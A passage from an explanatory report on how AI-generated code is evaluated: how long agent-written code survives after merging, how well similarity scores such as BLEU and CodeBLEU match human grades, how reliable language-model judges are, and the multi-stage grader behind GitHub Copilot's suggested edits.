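A merged pull request may also contain a good deal of human work. The closest evidence comes from Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, whose earlier study checked 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents. The agent had made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, a person had made them in 6.2%, 21.8% were mixed, and the rest were unclear. These shares are approximate because a single researcher assigned the labels and the sample set a quota for each agent.

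The 67.1% may include pull requests that the agent revised at a reviewer's request, because an audit of authorship would find only the agent's work in them. Where Kraishan had review records, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 formal requests for changes. Identifying the pull requests merged as first submitted would require comparing their first and last versions.

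### Maintenance after the merge

Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for commits (recorded sets of changes) labelled in their messages as reverting earlier work. He found such reverts for 6.1% of pull requests from Codex, 14.5% from Devin and 11.5% from people. The rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate.

He searched for reverts in the history of the file that each pull request changed most. This method could count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file, and it would miss cases where a maintainer rewrote the code instead of reverting it. The agents' pull requests came from 2,807 projects and the human ones from only 810 of these, so part of the difference may come from how often each project reverts code.

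A second measure, churn, is the number of later commits to that file per 100 lines in the pull request. Its median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, mostly because Claude Code's pull requests were larger. The median pull request had 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. At those sizes, both churn figures correspond to between two and three later commits. The actual number of later commits was only slightly lower for Claude Code.

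Other researchers track individual lines of code to see how long they last. Published findings differ on whether agents' code lasts for less time than human code, about as long, or longer. Rahman and colleagues tested how much these conclusions depend on the method. They tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and analysed them in 88 ways.

The main measure is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means a surviving line from an agent is 20% less likely to be modified at any given time than a surviving human line. A ratio above 1 means agents' lines are modified sooner. Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code are grouped together because developers supervise them to some degree, while Devin is separate because it works more independently.

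| Method | Supervised agents | Devin | 95% interval for Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of added lines counts once | 0.83 | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line counts once, including third-party and generated files | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.15 to 1.04 |
| Each line counts once, without one very large Devin pull request | 0.89 | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |

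Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code if every line counts equally, but not if every pull request or block does. Most of this difference comes from a single pull request of 36,537 lines, which contains 41.7% of all Devin's lines and which hardly anyone changed. Without it, the estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.42.

The fourth row gives the results when the analysis includes files that people did not write by hand. Human pull requests contained 96% of the lines in third-party and bundled files, which projects often replace all at once. Counting these replacements makes human code look short-lived.

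Statistical assumptions matter as much. One commit often changes many lines, so those lines are not independent evidence. When comparisons across projects treated each line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three did when they accounted for lines being grouped by project. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable difference for Devin when they compared code within the same projects, but only 31 projects had both Devin's code and human code.

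The results for the supervised agents are more consistent. Their code lasted longer in 24 of the 44 analyses that allow for grouping, showed no difference in 19 and was modified sooner in one. Most of this code came from Copilot, and all of it dates from 2025 or earlier.

Neither study records how the merged code would have scored on a benchmark. They compare agents with people, so they can't show whether a model with higher test scores writes code that lasts longer.

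### What an edit means

Rahman and colleagues classified the reasons for later changes and estimated that only about one in four fixed a defect, in both agents' and humans' code. Most of the others added features or improved code that already worked, so an edit is not necessarily a complaint. Barnett found that agents' pull requests more often needed a later fix, but that result concerns whole pull requests and does not directly contradict Rahman's estimate.

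In one illustration, a developer renames a variable and replaces `price * 0.9` with `price * 0.8`. The original function may have been exactly what the developer wanted until the shop decided to offer a larger discount. An edit can even be a sign of approval, since people build on code they find useful. In 14 of the 20 cases the researchers examined in which Devin changed its own merged code, it was continuing the same job.

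Unchanged code is an equally ambiguous sign of satisfaction. The anagram program will stay as it is until someone enters two words that expose its fault. A script that its user runs once and forgets will remain unchanged for years. The sixty lines of nested conditions in the earlier example may remain because nobody dares to change them.

Researchers could learn more by asking users, when they edit code, whether they are fixing a fault, adjusting the style or adding something new. The answers would distinguish code that users rejected from code that no longer meets their needs because those needs have grown. Users can't report faults they haven't noticed, so researchers would also need to test some of the code that users left unchanged.

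## Can a similarity score or a language model stand in for the human grader?

Human grades are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. Similarity scores can distinguish a much better model from a much worse one, but they are unreliable when the models are close in quality. A language model can answer the same questions as a human grader, including whether a faulty program is still useful, but its answers need to be checked against people's, particularly for near-correct code.

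### How similarity scores work

The scores differ in what they compare between a generated program and the reference solution.

- BLEU compares runs of one to four tokens (names, numbers and symbols).
- ChrF compares runs of one to six characters, and gives extra weight to how much of the reference the program covers.
- CodeBLEU gives 20% of its weight to shared tokens, 40% to grammatical structure and 40% to data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others.
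- RUBY compares graphs of how the parts of each program depend on one another. If it can't build the graphs, it compares grammatical structure, and failing that, the text.

BLEU multiplies its four overlap rates together, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. If only the fourth token of a seven-token line is wrong, every run of four tokens includes the mistake, so standard BLEU gives the line a score of zero. Some versions smooth the score to avoid this.

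A useless program can get a BLEU score of 48 out of 100. In an example from Evtikhiev and Sokolov, the task is to join the strings 'a', 'b' and 'c' into one. A model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join anything and gets one of the letters wrong. A model that always produced code like this would average about 50, as would a model that solved half its tasks perfectly and scored zero on the rest, but users would find the second model far more useful.

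### Do the scores agree with human grades?

Evtikhiev and Sokolov tested six similarity measures against the helpfulness grades described earlier. The main comparison used 472 short Python tasks from CoNaLa, a collection of Stack Overflow questions. Sixteen people graded the generated programs, and each program received about 4.5 grades on average. The table shows the results for the five models, with the human grades converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

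| Model | Human grade | BLEU | ChrF | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 8.7 | 12.4 | 17.5 | 31.0 |
| TranX | 26.7 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| TranX, pretrained | 35.2 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| TranX, pretrained and reranked | 40.1 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 34.3 |
| Codex | 59.9 | 33.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 |

ChrF ranks the models in the same order as the graders did. BLEU scores Codex about the same as the best version of TranX, although the graders scored Codex 20 points higher. CodeBLEU also gets the order right, but its scores for the three versions of TranX are too close to be statistically distinguishable.

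Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers created synthetic models by replacing between 1% and 30% of a real model's programs with ones that people had graded higher or lower. This gave them more than 3,000 pairs. They counted a mismatch when a measure's scores and the human grades favored different models, or when only one of them showed a significant difference.

ChrF had the fewest mismatches, at 8.5% of pairs, and RUBY had the most, at 19.2%. CodeBLEU had 16.5% and BLEU 18.0%. About 60% of BLEU's mismatches were pairs that it couldn't separate but the graders could.

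None of the measures agreed with the graders at least 95% of the time when the models' scores were less than five points apart. Even when BLEU scores differed significantly, by five to ten points, BLEU disagreed with the graders on 12% of pairs. Papers at the time sometimes claimed progress from a one-point difference.

These thresholds are specific to this set of tasks. The 3,000 pairs are not independent evidence, because the synthetic models share most of their programs. The study also can't show how well a similarity score judges a single program. Evtikhiev and Sokolov cite earlier work on machine translation, which found that a stable score for a single item takes about 15 grades.

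### Why measures designed for code did no better

Most CoNaLa programs are a single line, so CodeBLEU and RUBY had little structure to compare. But they also did poorly on the longer programs that describe Hearthstone cards. CodeBLEU's results differed from the graders' on 62.5% of pairs there, against 20.9% for ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of tokens two programs share. These figures are rough, because all the synthetic models came from two real ones that people graded almost equally.

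A more basic problem is that right and wrong programs often have the same structure. The reference program for the card Archmage includes the line `return Minion(4, 7, spell_damage = 1)`. If a model writes 4 instead of 7, the card is wrong. But CodeBLEU ignores such values when it compares grammatical structure, and changing a number doesn't affect the dependencies between variables, which it also compares. The wrong program therefore gets full marks on both structural parts, which carry 80% of CodeBLEU's weight. A correct program organized differently would lose marks on both.

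CodeBLEU emphasizes structure, which makes it less sensitive to the small faults that separate near-correct code from correct code. A changed digit at least lowers edit similarity.

### What researchers ask a model judge

A model judge receives a prompt containing the task, the generated program, a guideline and sometimes a reference solution. It writes a reply, from which software extracts a score or a yes-or-no answer. Researchers who need a verdict apply a rule to the score, such as counting a score of 3 or 4 out of 4 as satisfactory. The judge normally reads the program without running it.

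The simplest question to ask a language model judge is whether the program is correct. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, gave judges a function's description, name and inputs, along with a program to assess. In the version that worked best, the judge first reasoned step by step about whether the program met every functional requirement. A second prompt included this reasoning and asked for a final "Yes" or "No". By this standard, the dictionary program that drops zeros along with None should get a "No", even if it is easy to repair.

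Zhuo (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Code Generation*, had GPT-3.5 rate usefulness instead. The method, later known as ICE-Score, gives the model the same descriptions of scores from 0 to 4 that Evtikhiev and Sokolov gave their graders. The dictionary program could then get a 3, the score for code that "needs to be slightly changed".

Zhuo also wrote a prompt for scoring correctness from 0 to 4. A 0 means the program would fail every possible test and a 4 means it would pass them all, but the prompt doesn't define the scores in between. The dictionary program would pass some tests and fail others, so the judge could reasonably give it a 1, 2 or 3.

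A judge can also predict what users will do. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict which suggestions programmers had accepted in *The RealHumanEval*. Nobody needs to know in advance what users care about, because a language model proposes criteria and turns them into 17 judges. The system combines these with existing measures from a bank of 48, narrows the list to 30, and uses past human decisions to choose and weight about five.

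CodeAssistBench judges programs by "satisfaction conditions" extracted from each user's real conversation. If a user has mentioned that a zero is a real answer in their survey, the judge can check whether the program keeps zeros. This is much more specific than asking whether a program needs only a minor edit. But if the user never thought about zeros, the conversation won't include the condition needed to catch a program that drops them.

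Finally, a judge can explain what is wrong. In *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a large model assesses a smaller model's attempt at a problem and points out the errors. The smaller model then asks questions and tries again. On coding problems, an assessment partway through the conversation raised pass@5 by an average of 10 percentage points for one small model and 2.4 for another. Tests decided whether the final answers were correct, so the benefit did not depend on the judge's opinion. However, the researchers selected problems that the large model could already solve, and a judge that can't solve the problem may give worse advice.

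### How well do judges agree with people and tests?

Zhuo compared the judge's scores with the CoNaLa grades and with test results on HumanEval. The table gives Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same programs. Tau is 1 when the two orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. CodeBERTScore uses a small neural network to compare a program with the reference.

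| | Human usefulness grades | Test results, Python |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| ChrF | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| CodeBERTScore, best version | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3.5 without a reference | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 with a reference | 0.55 | 0.32 |

GPT-3.5 matched the usefulness grades better than any similarity score, even without a reference solution. It was only slightly better at predicting whether Python programs passed their tests, but its advantage was larger for Java and C++. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because pass-or-fail results create many ties, which limit how high tau can go.

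Crupi and colleagues tested correctness more thoroughly, by having eight language models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions and comparing the judgments with test results. They first removed problems with unreliable tests, including 26 Java problems whose tests passed a function that did nothing useful.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but its kappa with the tests was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones.

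These error rates make a judge's verdict weak evidence about a single program. If 60% of a model's Java programs are correct, the judge accepts 63.2% of all the programs (0.6 × 72% + 0.4 × 50%). Of the accepted programs, 68% are correct, not much better than the 60% without a judge.

They also shrink the differences between models. A second model with 70% correct programs would score 65.4%, so a ten-point difference in correctness becomes 2.2 points. With a large enough sample, the judge would still rank the two models correctly, provided that it makes the same kinds of error on both.

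That condition may not hold. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of all the correct Java functions. Crupi and colleagues conclude that judges underestimate human code. Their measure exaggerates the contrast, because a judge can't overestimate functions that are all correct, but the difference between 47% and 28% suggests that the judge was harsher on human code. GPT-4-turbo also overestimated its own code more than other models' code, but the difference was negligible.

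The strongest judge in that study dates from late 2023, and current models are much better at programming, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to how many faults a current judge would miss. The calculations still apply to any judge whose error rates are known.

Predicting acceptance is harder. On the *RealHumanEval* data, Ryan and colleagues report a tau of 0.07 for a plain GPT-4o-mini judge and 0.03 for a plain Qwen3-32B judge. AutoMetrics raised these to 0.16 and 0.15. The best existing measure in their bank reached 0.14 without any new judges.

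Even a perfect prediction would give a tau below 1 here. The maximum would be about 0.71, with the usual correction for ties, if users accepted half of the suggestions and no two suggestions had the same score. A tau of 0.16 is still low. Acceptance depends partly on things the code doesn't reveal, such as whether the programmer wanted a suggestion at that moment, so no judge could predict it very closely from the code alone.

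### GitHub's grader for suggested edits

GitHub Copilot suggests edits while a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett et al., 2026) describes the multi-stage automated grader that scored the model's suggestions during training.

1. Fixed rules reject suggestions with obvious defects, such as an invalid line number or an edit that stops working code from compiling.
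2. If the right response was to suggest nothing, any suggestion fails and silence passes.
3. Otherwise, a model judge scores the suggestion from 0 to 1, and it needs at least 0.8 to pass. The judge considers 14 criteria, including whether the edit is correct, necessary and in line with what the programmer seems to be doing. If the model stayed silent when an edit was expected, another version of the judge decides whether that was reasonable, with a threshold of 0.5.
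4. Additional judges look for faults that the main judge tends to overlook. One rejects incomplete code, such as a test without the line that checks the result. A suggestion that fails one of these checks gets zero, whatever its main score.

The main judge receives the expected edit as an example of a good answer, so a suggestion can pass without matching its text, which avoids the main weakness of similarity scores.

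The threshold gives no partial credit, so a suggestion that scores 0.7 gets the same zero as a nonsensical one. Another of GitHub's benchmarks gives 1 for a good suggestion, 0.1 for an acceptable one and 0 for a bad one. By contrast, the combined score discussed earlier would give many near-correct programs more than 0.9. GitHub's strictness makes sense for suggestions that nobody requested, because each one interrupts the programmer, but someone who has asked for a whole program might prefer a near-correct answer to none.

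GitHub adjusted the main judge to match users' behaviour. An AI agent compared the judge's verdicts with records of suggestions that users had accepted or rejected, rewrote the judge's instructions, and repeated this 24 times. Wrong rejections fell by 8.4% and wrong acceptances by 1.1%. The gains were small, and GitHub measured them on the same examples it had used for the adjustments.

GitHub then tried candidate models on randomly chosen users. Across 20 such experiments, no correlation between benchmark scores and users' behaviour was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The most promising benchmark had a judge predict whether users would accept or reject suggestions. Models with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer suggestions dismissed, with rank correlations of −0.71 in the first phase of development and −0.45 in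 the second. Each phase had at most ten experiments for this comparison, so even these correlations could be partly due to chance. Most candidates had also passed earlier screening, which leaves less variation for a benchmark to predict.

Users' reactions also depend on how the editor presents a suggestion, which a judge cannot assess from the code alone. When GitHub stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, even though the model was the same.

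GitHub also could not rely on the measurements alone. At one stage, two candidate models met all the numerical criteria, including those from the experiments with users, but people testing them inside the company still found duplicated code, misplaced insertions and too many suggestions. GitHub then turned some of the failures these testers found into 19 test cases, which a model judge now uses to screen new versions.

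### Faults that both the judge and the user miss

A judge is most valuable when it finds faults that the user would overlook, but the faults hardest for people to see can also be hard for a model to detect. When Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of wrong programs that their eight judges had accepted, the largest group, 37%, contained incorrect behaviour that the judge had not detected. One example was a missing check for empty values that was explicitly requested in the task description. The dictionary program has a similar fault.

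Suppose a user misses 30% of faults and the judge misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 15%. If the judge catches only faults the user would have found anyway, together they still miss 30%, and the judge has saved some reading time without making the code safer. A study that reports only the judge's overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases.

A language model that catches bugs planted in correct programs can still miss the mistakes that models make. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had accepted, and used a tool to insert a bug into each. The judges rejected at least 88% of the altered functions, but GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions that models wrote. An automatically inserted bug may look out of place, while a model's own mistake usually fits the surrounding code.

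The researchers also rewrote the same functions without changing what they did, for example by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions it had previously accepted. It may therefore have rejected some of the buggy code because the code looked different, rather than because of the bug.

Running the code gives a judge information that reading it can't, provided someone chooses an input that exposes the fault, such as a zero for the dictionary program.

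### Vague guidelines and consistent mistakes

Researchers who use a model judge still need to define a minor edit, because the model, like a person, has to interpret phrases like "slightly changed". When several graders interpret such a phrase differently, their disagreement shows researchers that the guideline is unclear. A single judge may apply one interpretation every time, so its scores look precise even if the guideline is unclear.

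An unclear task has the same effect. In 27% of the wrong acceptances that Crupi and colleagues examined, the task description was ambiguous, and the judge had accepted a program that followed a reasonable reading the tests did not allow. A stronger judge might still accept many of these programs, and users who meant the task that way would accept them too.

Asking a judge the same question several times measures its consistency but not its accuracy. If the judge overlooks the missing zero in all five runs, its verdicts will agree perfectly. A majority vote among repeated runs of one model helps little because the runs share the model's systematic errors. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

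A correct average can be just as misleading. Crupi and colleagues describe a judge that assesses ten programs, five correct and five wrong, and gets all ten verdicts wrong. It still marks five programs as correct, so its average is right. Researchers would discover the problem only by checking each verdict against the program's true result.

Wrong rejections matter too, particularly if a developer spends time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. In a third of the wrong rejections that Crupi and colleagues examined, the judge reported a fault in a statement that was not in the program, or reported that something was missing when it was there. Requiring the judge to quote the faulty line, or to supply an input that makes the program fail, would make such errors easy to check.

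### When is an automatic grader good enough?

Similarity scores are still useful when there are no tests and the expected differences are large. A sharp fall in ChrF after a change to a model is a good reason to look at its output, but a rise of one or two points is not enough to claim an improvement.

Model judges suit jobs where their mistakes do little harm or where another check catches them. They can sort thousands of programs so that people read the doubtful ones first, or check a precise requirement that is awkward to test. They also seem better at assessing explanations than code. When GPT-4-turbo rated summaries of code on how fully they described it, its agreement with people (alpha) was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, compared with 0.81 and 0.69 among the human graders.

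Researchers should not rely on an automated judge alone to decide whether a near-correct program is acceptable unless they have tested the judge on such programs. A random sample may contain too few of them. If 20% of programs are near-correct, a sample of 200 includes about 40, and the standard error of the judge's agreement with people on those 40 could be as high as 8 percentage points. Researchers should grade extra near-correct programs and, in any overall score, weight near-correct programs by their actual share of all programs.

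Having people grade a random sample of the programs can also correct the judge's overall score. Suppose a judge grades 2,000 programs and people grade a random 200 of them. Researchers can then adjust the judge's acceptance rate on all 2,000 by the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts on the 200.

| Method | Standard error of the acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 200 human grades alone | 3.5 points |
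| With a judge that disagrees with people on 5% of programs | 1.9 points |
| With a judge that disagrees with people on 37% of programs | 4.2 points |

GPT-4-turbo's error rates on Java would produce the 37% if people's verdicts matched the tests. With a judge that weak, the researchers would get a more precise answer from the 200 human grades alone. In this example, the simple correction helps only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer than about 24% of programs. More elaborate methods reduce the harm by giving a weak judge less weight, but they can't make it informative.

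The programs used for this check should be different from those used to write or adjust the judge's instructions. Ryan and colleagues found that AutoMetrics stopped improving after about 80 human labels, so tuning a judge need not require many labels, but those 80 can't also serve as an independent test. The check also has to be repeated when the underlying model changes. Ryan and colleagues report that measures developed with one model performed worse with another, and they recommend redeveloping them for each new model.

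The human graders should resemble the intended users and should not have a reference solution if those users won't have one. But such graders will miss some faults, and a judge that misses the same ones will appear to agree with them perfectly. Researchers therefore also need to test the sampled programs with inputs chosen to expose silent faults, then tell the graders the results and ask whether they would still accept the code.
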